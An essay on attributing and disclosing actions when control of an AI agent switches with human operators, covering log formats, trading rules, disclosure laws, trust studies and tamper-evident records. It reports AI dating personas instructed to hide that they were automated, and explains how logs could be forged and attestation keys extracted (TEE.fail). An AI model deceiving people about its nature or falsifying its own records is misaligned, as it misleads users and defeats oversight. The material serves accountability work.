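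| Under what authority | Optional reference to a policy | Permissions and their expiry time | The authority that everyone in the call chain has in common |
| Human intervention | Optional "override" field | Separate records of approvals and refusals | No separate field |
| Who held control | No field | No field | No field |

To test them, suppose the operator refunds the £140 at 14:05:40. At 14:06:00 she hands back control with a private note, "offer him free delivery next time", and ten seconds later the AI sends the customer that offer.

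Sharif's format suits a correction better than a takeover. Its override field holds the operator's ID, her reason, and the action the AI would have taken without her. These details fit a case where an operator overrules a specific decision, such as the AI's refusal to refund the split boots. After a takeover, there may be no such action to record, because the AI has stopped planning. The log can show that the AI paused at 14:05:05 and resumed at 14:06:00, but not who was in control in between. The refund would appear as a tool call by the agent, which Sharif defines as autonomous software.

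Because the override field is optional, an entry without it could mean that no human intervened or that nobody recorded the intervention. The field is also missing from the columns that Sharif lists for spreadsheet exports, so a manager who reviews the log in a spreadsheet might see no sign of human involvement.

To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and allows only their hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. If the operator edited the AI's draft, the hashes would show that the final message was different, but not which words the operator changed. To see the changes, the shop would have to keep both texts in a separate system.

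Kuehlewind and Birkholz's records come closer, because each action has an actor with a type. The AI could be the actor for the parcel lookup and operator-17 for the refund, with a shared trace number linking both actions to one task. The shop would need to add a type for operators, since the draft's "user" is the person or organisation that the agent acts for. The draft's separate record of changes in authorisation isn't a good place to log a takeover, because permission isn't the same as control. The operator has permission to make refunds all day, including while the AI is running the chat. The draft also has no field for the name that the customer saw, so the refund's entry wouldn't show that it came from "Robin". This version of the draft expired on 19 November 2026.

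Besanson's format could name the operator as both planner and executor of the refund, but the call chain could limit her authority. In SARC, an action has only the authority that all parties in the chain share, so adding a party can reduce that authority but never increase it. If the log placed the operator after the AI in the chain, she would be bound by the AI's £100 limit and couldn't refund £140. People often take over from an AI because they are allowed to do more. The log could avoid this problem by starting a new branch from the shop to the operator, since SARC arranges its records as a tree. But the entry wouldn't show that the new branch was a takeover rather than a separate task.

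### The missing fields

These formats already record the action and the actor. Five more fields would cover this case: the name shown to the recipient, who held control when the command was given, the number of that control period, any human input, and who could have stopped the action. The period number points to the takeover or handback in the control record, so nobody has to match the two logs by time.

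| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:04:50 | 14:05:40 | 14:06:10 |
| Action | Looked up the parcel | Refunded £140 | Offered free delivery |
| Actor | robin-ai | operator-17 | robin-ai |
| Name shown | Robin | Robin | Robin |
| Held control | robin-ai | operator-17 | robin-ai |
| Period of control | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Human input | None | Full control | Private note from operator-17, with a link to its text |
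| Could have stopped it | Nobody | operator-17, for 30 seconds | Nobody |

Without the human-input field, the free delivery in the third line would look like the AI's idea. The field should be compulsory, with "none" as a possible answer, so that a blank always means something went wrong.

Recording both the actor and the holder of control lets the shop detect when its lock has failed. The two match in all three lines, but they would differ if the AI made a refund during the 25 seconds when its old token still worked. The entry would then show robin-ai as the actor and operator-17 in control.

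Software should fill in these fields automatically, as with crash reports. The last field will show only who had a Cancel button and for how long, not whether that person knew enough to use it.

### When a user takes over a browser

Separate credentials are much harder to arrange when the AI works inside a web browser. After a login, most websites give the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request so that the site recognises the account. The cookie stays the same whether the human or the AI is controlling the browser. Once the user of OpenAI's Operator had typed in the password, the AI could continue in the same logged-in session, which is probably why the ticket seller's website couldn't tell them apart.

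This amounts to impersonation in Jones and colleagues' sense, although nobody issued a token for it. A website that accepted delegation tokens could tell the user and the AI apart. While the AI was browsing, the token would name the user as subject and, in its "act" line, the AI as actor. If the user took over, that line would disappear, because she would be acting for herself. But a site built for human visitors will probably receive only the ordinary login.

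The company that supplies the browsing agent is better placed to keep a record, though it has good reasons not to record everything. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it said the agent did not collect or screenshot what users typed during a takeover. This protects passwords and card numbers, but it also leaves a gap in the record where the human acted.

A gap in the log is still useful if its start and end are known. If the AI's last screenshot before the takeover shows one concert ticket in the basket and its first screenshot afterwards shows two, the user probably added the second, unless the website changed the basket. The supplier could also log whether each click came from the AI's software or the user's mouse, without storing anything the user typed.

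Even a perfect log of clicks can be misleading. Suppose the AI puts four tickets in the basket instead of two and hands control to the user for payment, and she types in her card number and presses Pay. The log will show that she bought four tickets. To show the AI's part, the browser has to record who last changed each box on the form. That record would show that the AI set the quantity and the user entered the card number and pressed Pay. It would not establish whether she should have noticed the quantity.

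### What trading rules already require

Futures exchanges have dealt with a similar problem for years, because people and algorithms send orders through the same systems. CME Group, which runs several large American exchanges, requires every order to carry an operator ID and a flag that shows whether it was manual or automated.

Under CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020), a person may never let anyone else use their individual ID. An algorithm's orders carry the ID of whoever is monitoring it, even if someone else launched it. People who run an algorithm together can share a team ID, but they need a different one when a shift change alters the team. A team ID is valid only for automated orders, so a team member who enters an order by hand must use their own ID, as must a risk manager who intervenes manually.

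The operator ID on an automated order therefore identifies a person or team who could probably have stopped the order. None of the three AI formats records this. Anyone who monitors an algorithm for longer than a normal shift must also be able to show, on request, that they have an effective way of doing so. Other traders can't see the ID. A shop could do the same for Robin by naming the operator on watch in the log of the AI's refunds but not in the chat.

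The flag needs a rule for orders that a person and an algorithm both shaped. Under CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), an order is manual if a person enters it directly and the whole order goes to the exchange immediately. If a person enters an order but an algorithm then manages how it reaches the exchange, it is automated. ICE Futures U.S.'s *Tag 1028 (“Manual Order Indicator”) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sets out the same rule.

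So the flag depends on the last step before the exchange, not on who made the decision. By this test, Robin's £93 refund would be automated, even though the operator decided to waive the return window. Robin's reply would be manual because the operator pressed Send, even though the AI wrote 25 of its 28 words. When a trader changes an algorithm's settings by hand, the orders that follow still count as automated, so the trader is in much the same position as an operator who sends the AI a hidden instruction.

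The exchanges enforce the flag differently. According to CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*, CME's system rejects messages with an invalid flag value. ICE Futures U.S. accepts unflagged orders from outside software, though it may investigate them later. A shop that wants complete records would do better to follow CME and have its payment system refuse any refund without an actor's name.

ICE also labels every order from its own web page and mobile app as manual, and users can't change the label. That made sense when only people could use a web page. If a trader let an AI browsing agent place orders there, ICE's system would presumably label those orders manual.

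Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, the European Union's transaction reports have one field for the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm responsible for executing the transaction. When several people or algorithms took part in the execution, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance.

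For the £93 refund, the European fields would list the operator for the decision and the AI for the execution. This is much better than a single "automated" flag, but a decision field that holds only one name would still wrongly attribute the extra £9 for the socks to the operator, when the AI chose the amount as well as sending the payment.

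## Telling the person on the other side who is acting

Customers never see the log. The shoe shop could record every takeover and edit to the second and still show the customer only the name Robin. The customer has his own reasons to want to know who is acting, because during the chat he has to decide how much to confide, how far to trust an answer, and whether to ask for somebody else.

Companies have misled recipients in both directions, by passing off human work as AI and AI work as human.

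### Human work presented as AI

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phones restaurants and salons to make bookings. Google's chief executive presented it as entirely automated, according to Gizmodo Australia. A year later Google confirmed to the New York Times that people in a call centre began about 25% of the calls and that 15% needed human intervention, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). In the newspaper's tests, people completed three of the four successful bookings.

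It is unclear whether the 15% is a share of the calls that the AI began, as Gizmodo Australia reads it, or of all calls. A human took part in about 36% of all calls on the first reading and 40% on the second. Humans made some of these calls as a precaution, not because the AI's speech had failed. Android Authority (2019) lists reasons a booking could be sent to a person, such as a name that looked like a prank or a phone number from outside the United States.

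Thubron recalls in *A quarter of Google Duplex calls are made by humans* that Google had already promised Duplex would identify itself on calls, after critics objected that it tricked people into thinking it was human. That promise helped the restaurant, but not the user who had asked for a table and probably assumed that software was making the call.

Presto Automation sold a voice assistant that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that the first version to use Presto's own technology needed a human for every order. Software turned the driver's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software turned the confirmation back into speech. The driver heard only the software, even though a person had entered the order.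 In a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. Only help from restaurant staff counted as intervention, so an order that a worker in Manila typed in full still counted as non-intervention. Several executives knew that this would mislead people. One warned colleagues in January 2023 that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto explained the figures publicly only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it to commit no further violations.

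The case of Nate, a shopping app, is more extreme but less certain, because it rests on an indictment. Users tapped "buy", and AI was supposed to complete the purchase on any shop's website. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. The founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly raised more than $40 million while telling investors that people handled only unusual cases. CBS News reports that the company set up another call centre after a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021.

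Nate apparently had good records. It kept a dashboard of its automation rate, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to it and told staff that the data was a trade secret. The story came out through the press when The Information reported in 2022, three years before the indictment, that Nate used human labour (Fortune, 2025). Both cases concerned what the companies told investors. The charges did not name as victims the drivers who ordered burgers or the shoppers who handed their card details to an unseen contractor.

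Sometimes the worker is uninformed too, and doesn't know whether the recipient expects a human or an AI. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a chat worker in Nairobi, earned $0.05 a message for playing invented lovers. *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) describes how he took over conversations that had gone on for days and continued them so that the user wouldn't notice a new person. The preface describes the work as impersonating AI companions, but in the body Asia is less sure. Users sometimes tested him with questions that seemed designed to catch a bot, and he came to suspect that some of them had paid for an AI partner, though the company never told him.

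Asia's employer kept track of who was typing. Each worker's messages carried a code, so he could see where his own ended and a colleague's began, and the platform periodically made workers prove that they weren't bots. He believed that users saw neither the codes nor the checks.

With robots, the recipient is often someone watching a video. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small site's check of ten robot makers' videos, found that three labelled the robot autonomous, one was partly labelled, five gave no indication, and one had no captions to check. None indicated when a person was steering. In a Wall Street Journal test of NEO, 1X's home robot, a remote operator ran the robot and told the reporter so. 1X's launch video marked the scenes in which NEO acted alone.

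Marking only the autonomous scenes is honest, but it relies on viewers knowing that a person in a headset controlled the unmarked ones. In another maker's video, a scene may be unmarked only because nobody added a caption.

### AI text under a human name

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that hid from users whether a human or an AI was talking to them. The Chinese studio behind the apps advertised them as fully human but ran about three AI personas for each real person, and it instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas, powered by Anthropic's model Claude, talked to at least 25,000 people.

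The real people were hired to do what the AI couldn't, such as live video calls, which also reassured users who had begun to doubt. When these workers sent messages, they tapped one of three replies proposed by a smaller model, and that reply was sent instead of any that Claude was about to send. A video call therefore gave a user good evidence that a person existed, but very little evidence about who wrote the next message. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details to Apple and Google. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another mixed romance scam, in which a fake dating agency combined an automated chatbot with people prompting ChatGPT by hand.

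The best-known case of AI text in a human conversation is Koko, a service where people support each other through mental health problems. Commentators often misreport the case. In October 2022, Koko let its volunteers generate replies with OpenAI's GPT-3, then edit, send or reject them. About 4,000 people received 30,000 such messages. Co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that recipients rated them higher than purely human ones, but that the approach "didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped write them. Readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users. Critical reports followed, including Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023).

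In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said the "people" were himself and his team. He said users had learned about the bot when they signed up, and each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If so, the label was accurate, though users couldn't tell from it whether a volunteer had rewritten the draft or just pressed Send. Koko ended the trial after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile". When it later gave users a choice, most opted out of AI help, according to National Geographic.

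In 2023, several American hospital systems also began using AI software that drafts answers to patients' questions for a clinician to edit and send. Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford and found that they used the drafts for about 20% of replies on average. UC San Diego Health told patients in a note that software had generated part of the message and that the doctor had reviewed it. Some other hospitals chose not to add a note, so their patients saw only the doctor's name.

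### What a label can express

If control of an agent switches between a human and an AI three times in fifteen minutes, a single notice at the top of the chat can't show who is acting at each point. Labels on individual messages or lines can, as long as the available labels include one that describes what happened.

Google's Business Messages, a business chat service that closed in 2024, let a business mark the sender of each message as a bot or a human and announce that a representative had joined or left. Telegram's software interface names the bot that sent a message for a business account, but supplies the name only with the business's own outgoing messages, so the customer doesn't get it.

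Platforms can also use labels for their own purposes. Meta normally gives a business 24 hours to answer a customer on Messenger, but allows seven days if the business tags the reply as coming from a human agent. A business sending an automated reply after 24 hours therefore has a reason to tag it as human.

For images, video and documents, the main scheme is C2PA, named after the coalition of technology and media companies that maintains it. A C2PA record is a signed list of what happened to a file. Each step can have a source type, which distinguishes content that generative AI created, content that combines AI output with other material, and edits that a human made with ordinary tools. A record can show that AI created something and a person then changed it, if the software recorded both steps.

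Programmers have the most direct vocabulary for saying who acted. Agent Trace, a format that the coding company Cursor published in January 2026, labels ranges of lines in a program as "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". "Mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. "Unknown" distinguishes code whose origin nobody could establish from code that nobody labelled.

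Applied to Robin's chat, the three schemes would probably give these results:

| What happened | Bot-or-human field | C2PA source types | Agent Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI writes and sends | Bot | Created by generative AI | AI |
| The operator edits the AI's draft and sends it | Human | Created by generative AI, then edited by a human | Mixed |
| The AI follows the operator's private note | Bot | Created by generative AI | AI |
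| The operator types everything | Human | Created by a human | Human |

The schemes label the edited draft differently. A field with two values has to credit the whole refund message to the operator, who wrote 3 of its 28 words. "Mixed" is better, but it would also apply if she had only corrected a comma, so it can't show that her three words turned a refusal into a refund. None of the schemes work for the private note, because they describe how the text was produced and not who wanted it.

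Labels are also easy to lose. If the customer pastes Robin's reply into an email to his bank, the chat window's label isn't copied with it. A screenshot of an image doesn't carry the original's C2PA record, and many websites strip these records from uploaded files. C2PA can recover some of them by matching an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image against a database, but a short chat message has little room for either. Agent Trace attaches each label to line numbers in a specific version of a file. An optional hash of the text helps find lines that have moved, but it no longer matches if anyone changes a character.

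The worst loss of information about who wrote a message happens before the message leaves the company. An operator may copy a draft from an AI assistant and paste it into the reply box. The chat software then labels the text as human because it came from a human's account and keyboard.

### What the law requires

Most disclosure laws target AI that passes for human. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, whose rule on chatbots has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". People must be told by the time of the first interaction.

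Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, sound and images in a form that software can read. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or don't substantially alter what they receive, are exempt. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission has organised a code of practice on marking and labelling, and its first draft, from December 2025, distinguished fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content. The code covers marked and published content, not who is answering in a private chat.

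American states have taken narrower routes:

- California's 2019 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.
- Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer clearly asks.
- Maine forbids using a chatbot in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless the business gives clear notice.
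- New York requires AI companions to give notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.
- California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires notice where a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human.

These rules assume that an account is either a bot or a person. California's 2019 law defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions are not the result of a person. If operators write a third of Robin's messages, Robin may not count as a bot, and the law would then not apply to the two-thirds that the AI writes.

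Article 50 fits just as badly when control switches between an AI and a human during a chat. Suppose Robin opens at 14:00 with a notice that the customer is talking to an AI, an operator takes over at 14:05, and the AI returns at 14:17. The notice satisfies Article 50 at 14:00. It is false from 14:05 to 14:17, but Article 50 doesn't require a correction, because the duty concerns people who are dealing with an AI. If an operator had opened the chat and the AI had first joined at 14:17, the notice would presumably be due then. Article 50 has no rule on whether an earlier notice still counts when the AI returns.

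Utah's rule has a similar gap. If a customer asks at 14:06 whether he has reached a human, he gets a truthful yes, but an AI takes over eleven minutes later and he would have to keep asking to find out. New York's repeated notice comes closer to solving this, but it is given at set intervals rather than when control changes, and it applies to AI companions, not support chats.

None of these laws requires a human to disclose that he is not the AI. General bans on deceptive trade practices might apply, for example if a company sold customers private conversations with software but had strangers read them. Someone would first have to discover the deception, and the Presto and Nate cases suggest that investors' losses attract attention sooner than users' mistaken beliefs. Liability law separately determines who can be made to pay for a particular wrong answer.

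California law deals explicitly with mixed human and AI work in health care. Since January 2025, AB 3030 has required clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The clinic needs no disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

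The exemption makes sense if reviewing the draft makes it the doctor's own statement, much as signing it would, but less sense if the doctor only skims it. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care doctors answered simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and 35–45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. AB 3030 would not have required a label on those messages, although the AI had written every word.

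### How labels change trust

Businesses have a financial reason not to tell customers they are dealing with an AI. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or from human staff. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. The effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before, so it may well be smaller now that so many people have used it.

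The chatbot followed the same script with and without the label, so the label must have caused the fall in sales. The fall may reflect a problem with the label, but it may equally reflect how many of the sales made without it depended on a false belief that the seller was human.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) is closer to the problem of hidden operators, because the researchers told some participants that a human partner was a bot and others that a bot was a human. They told the rest the truth. Participants played a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better by cooperating. Bots drew more cooperation than humans did, but lost that advantage when participants knew they were bots. Participants stayed prejudiced against bots even after many rounds with a cooperative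 one.

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had participants describe a difficult situation and receive a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that could be true or false. AI replies made participants feel more heard than human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. This is consistent with Morris's account of Koko, in which messages were rated highly but still seemed hollow to people who knew how they were produced.

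Patients react more mildly to being told that AI wrote a message. Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 people about sample replies from a clinic. On a five-point scale, respondents were about 0.3 points more satisfied with the AI's drafts than with human ones, and learning that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by only about 0.1 points. Hiding the AI's role would therefore do very little to keep a hospital's patients happy.

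People may suspect AI involvement even when messages aren't labeled as AI-written. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People rated replies as more empathic when they believed a human had written them, but some participants suspected without prompting that the supposed human had used AI, and they gave lower ratings. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) tested trust in Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. Participants who thought AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as usual, but those who believed only some were AI-written distrusted the hosts whose profiles they took to be AI-written.

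A switching agent produces a mixed set of messages. Once customers know that Robin is sometimes a person, they may start guessing who wrote each message, and they may dismiss an operator's careful apology as software output. Accurate labels would at least protect the operator from this. But none of these experiments changed the author partway through a conversation, so they give only indirect evidence about how a switch affects trust when it happens.

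### The case for a seamless handover

The best argument for not announcing that a human operator has taken over from the AI is continuity. Customers hate explaining a problem twice, and they usually have to when they are transferred to a colleague. If the operator can read the whole chat and fix a refund in one sentence, an announcement only interrupts the conversation. It may also lead the customer to reopen points already settled with the AI, hoping a person will be more lenient. If the operator steps in for only a few seconds at a time to make corrections, there could be more notices than messages.

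A fairer version of the argument is that an AI label can leave people worse off if they discount good advice merely because of it. For example, the label doesn't help a patient if it leads him to ignore a correct answer about his medication.

The first argument is mistaken because keeping the conversation's history doesn't require hiding the change of speaker. The customer doesn't have to repeat himself because the operator has the transcript, and she has it whether or not he knows she is there. The shop only has to add one line, such as "You're now chatting with a member of our team, who has read the conversation so far." It doesn't have to reveal her name, just as a futures exchange doesn't reveal a trader's operator ID to the market.

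The argument about good advice is stronger, but it supports the company only where the company is a better judge of the advice than the customer. Customers also have other reasons to care who is acting. Someone may tell a machine about a debt or an illness because he thinks no person is reading, and if a person takes over without telling him, he is exposed to a stranger. Nate's users had the same interest in knowing who was handling their cards. A customer may also accept an AI's "we'll refund them anyway" as a promise because he believes a person with authority made it.

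Frequent switches between human and AI call for a label that doesn't interrupt the conversation. In 2023 California and Nevada allowed Mercedes-Benz to fit turquoise lights that show other road users when its automated system is driving. A chat could similarly mark each message "AI", "staff" or "AI draft, edited by staff", and use a full sentence only when a person first joins. Messages the AI writes under hidden instructions would need a label too, perhaps "AI, with staff guidance", because otherwise the operator could avoid being labelled by privately instructing the AI instead of typing.

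## Making the records hold up when the company keeps them

The company that deploys the agent usually produces the control records, audit logs and labels. If a log shows that people did work the company had sold as AI, the company has a reason to change the log. Even an honest company may be unable to prove that it changed nothing.

### Kasparov and the Deep Blue logs

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game but lost the second, in which the computer passed up an obvious chance to win pawns and gradually restricted his position instead. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that after the third game he suggested people might have been making the computer's moves. In the second game, the computer had found a bishop move that he thought only the world's best players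 could find, but had then overlooked a simple way for him to force a draw, which Kasparov also missed when he resigned.

The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three, found a drawback in its first choice and switched. It missed the draw because the draw lay slightly further ahead than it could search. This shows that the machine could have played both moves without human help, but we would need a record to know whether it did.

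Kasparov asked for printouts of the computer's analysis. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997) reported that IBM denied any wrongdoing and that its team leader promised to publish the logs in journals "in the near future". Later that month Kasparov wrote that he still didn't have the complete printouts. IBM eventually released detailed logs, and The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017) notes that they revealed several big mistakes by the machine.

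The logs partly supported IBM. In the comments under *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015), one reader quoted Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had trained Deep Blue, as saying that every move appeared in the logs as the computer's preferred line just before Deep Blue played it. The same reader objected that IBM could have added those lines before printing the logs. The logs could not rule this out, because only IBM had held them.

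The logs were also incomplete. *Deep Blue -- Part II* (Price, 1998) describes a talk by the machine's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who said that the stored logs were basic and could not capture what all the chess processors were doing. Hsu couldn't tell from them why the computer had rejected a queen move at the last minute. Price places the rejected queen move before a pawn capture, one move earlier than the bishop move that Schaeffer and Plaat discuss. Hsu also said that an outside programmer who had interpreted the printouts didn't know how to read them. He may have been right, but if only the company can read its logs, they are poor evidence in its favour.

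Replaying the position would not have settled the matter either. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996), Hsu told Horgan that the same program on the same hardware might choose a different move, because many processors searched in parallel. A different move on the second attempt would therefore not have proved cheating. Silver found that three leading chess programs of 2015 all chose the disputed pawn capture, so the move did not require a human, but a strong human might also have played it.

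Kasparov eventually changed his mind. Asked twenty years later whether Deep Blue had cheated, he said "no", as Schaeffer (2017) reports in *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*. So IBM was very probably innocent, but its records still couldn't clear it. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that IBM was both opponent and sponsor, and so paid even the neutral officials. For a rematch, Kasparov wanted an independent organiser and the logs of ten games that Deep Blue would play in front of his representative. IBM never gave him a rematch, but he was right to ask for witnesses before the games and not just documents afterwards.

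### Chaining the records together

A hash chain makes it harder to change a record after the fact. The hash function, H, always gives the same short code for the same text. Each new entry's hash covers both the new record and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

This toy version, which a reader can check by hand, uses the three actions from the missing-boots case. Each record becomes a four-digit number. The first digit is 1 for the AI or 2 for the operator, and the other three give the amount of money in pounds. Each new hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the record's number, is divided by 997. The chain starts from 0.

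| Record | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI looks up the parcel | 1000 | 0 × 31 + 1000 = 1000 | 3 |
| The operator refunds £140 | 2140 | 3 × 31 + 2140 = 2233 | 239 |
| The AI offers free delivery | 1000 | 239 × 31 + 1000 = 8409 | 433 |

Suppose the shop later wants the refund to look like the AI's work, and changes 2140 to 1140. The second hash should now be 236, which doesn't match the 239 in the log. If the shop replaces that hash too, the third one comes out as 340 instead of 433. The shop can recalculate the whole chain so that it is consistent, but anyone outside the shop who wrote down 433 on the day will know that the log has changed.

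The toy function is far too weak for real use. A record of the AI refunding £143 also hashes to 239, so the shop could substitute that record without changing any hash. Sharif's log format uses SHA-256, a standard function that produces 64-character hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

Even a strong hash can't detect a record that was false from the start. If the software labels the operator's refund "AI" at the moment she makes it, the hashes are 3, 236 and 340, and the chain is valid. Someone who wrote down 340 that afternoon would have excellent evidence that nobody had changed the records since, even though the label was false. If the software leaves the refund out, the chain has two records, with hashes 3 and 96, and is still valid.

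Privacy law adds a difficulty because a customer may ask the shop to delete his data. Sharif's format replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the chain intact. The shop could abuse this to remove an embarrassing entry, but the tombstone would show that a record had been there. The format also allows a fingerprint of the original content, so a customer who kept a copy could prove what the deleted record contained.

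### Signatures, witnesses and other people's records

A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds a particular key. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If operator-17 carries her private key on a small hardware device, the shop can't invent a refund in her name, and she can't easily deny one she signed.

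Signatures are much less useful against the opposite lie, that the AI did something an operator did. The shop's servers normally hold the AI's key, so the shop can sign an operator's refund as "robin-ai". Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend that an agent never sign with a long-lived key that several programs share. This limits which programs can sign as the AI, but the shop still runs the program that holds the key.

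An outside timestamping company can stop the shop from rewriting the whole chain. The shop sends the company its latest hash, and the company signs it with the time and returns it. The hash doesn't reveal the customer's data. A shop that does this every hour can still rewrite up to an hour of records, but it can't change the record of last week's refund when a complaint arrives. Sharif makes outside timestamps optional and recommends them only for systems at the upper levels of the format's trust scale. A shop that expects disputes could reasonably get a timestamp for every takeover.

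With an ordinary timestamping company, a dishonest shop could keep two chains, get both stamped, and give one to the regulator and the other to the customer's lawyer. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a transparency log, a public or shared list where parties can add entries but nobody can remove them. Every reader sees the same history, so both chains would be visible.

To find missing actions, an investigator needs records made by someone other than the shop. Kuehlewind and Birkholz have the outside service log each request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. If the payment company lists 214 refunds and Robin's log lists 212, two are missing from Robin's log. A customer's saved chat can also reveal a missing message. But neither the customer nor the payment company receives the operator's private notes to the AI, so the shop could leave those out without creating a mismatch.

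Sharif's format also distinguishes records that software wrote before an action from those it wrote afterwards. When an agent refuses to do something or refers it to a human, the record must come first. The distinction matters for attribution because a company could otherwise see how a refund turned out before deciding whether to attribute it to the human or the AI. The software fills in the field that shows which came first, so checking it requires an outside timestamp. If the payment system also refuses any refund without a timestamped record, the company can't leave refunds out of the log.

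A false "AI" label written as the action happens can still survive all these checks.

### Proving that only the AI could have acted

To rule out that lie, the shop has to show that no human could have used the AI's key. It can keep the key in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of a computer chip. The chip encrypts the memory of the program inside, so that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change it. The proof then works as follows:

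1. The developer publishes the program, and anyone can compute its hash.
2. The deployer starts the program in an enclave, where it generates a private key that never leaves.
3. The chip computes the hash of the program it has loaded. It signs that hash, together with the program's public key, using a secret from the factory.
4. An outsider checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with the published program's.
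5. Any message with a valid signature from the program's key must then have come from that program.

Steps 3 and 4 are called remote attestation. Kuehlewind and Birkholz treat it as a complement to the transparency log, since attestation concerns whether a record is authentic and the log concerns whether it existed when the company claims. They add that when a record lacks attestation, that is worth recording too.

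In October 2024 Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a group working with secure hardware, used an enclave to lock themselves out of an account on X. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024) describes how their program replaced the passwords of the X account and the email account behind it with random ones that only the program could access. It changed the email password too because anyone who could read the account's email could have reset the X password. The program was set to release the passwords after seven days. Until then, Nous and Teleport couldn't log in and type a post.

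Arrangements like this leave several ways for a human to influence what appears:

- **Prompts.** Whoever writes the AI's instructions can include "post the following sentence". The words would be human, with a genuine signature from the AI's program. Strangers who reply to the account also supply text that the model reads.
- **Configuration.** If the enclave calls a model on another company's server, somebody who can change the server's address can put a person at the other end.
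- **Updates.** A new version of the program may include a box for a human to type in. Its hash will be different, but this only helps if somebody checks every version.
- **Account recovery.** Staff at X or the email provider could reset a password, and an app with earlier permission to post might still have it.
- **Selection.** The makers control the power and the network. They could block a post they dislike, restart the program and wait for a better one.

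The developer can address the first two by hard-coding the prompt and settings in the published program, so that any change to them alters the hash. The last is harder, because no program can stop its owner from unplugging the machine it runs on.

The hardware can also be attacked. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys behind attestation on current Intel chips. With those keys, an attacker could forge the chip's signature. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which limits the risk from outside hackers. But in a dispute over who acted, the suspect is often the company that has the machine in its building. The evidence is much more convincing if an unrelated cloud provider runs the enclave.

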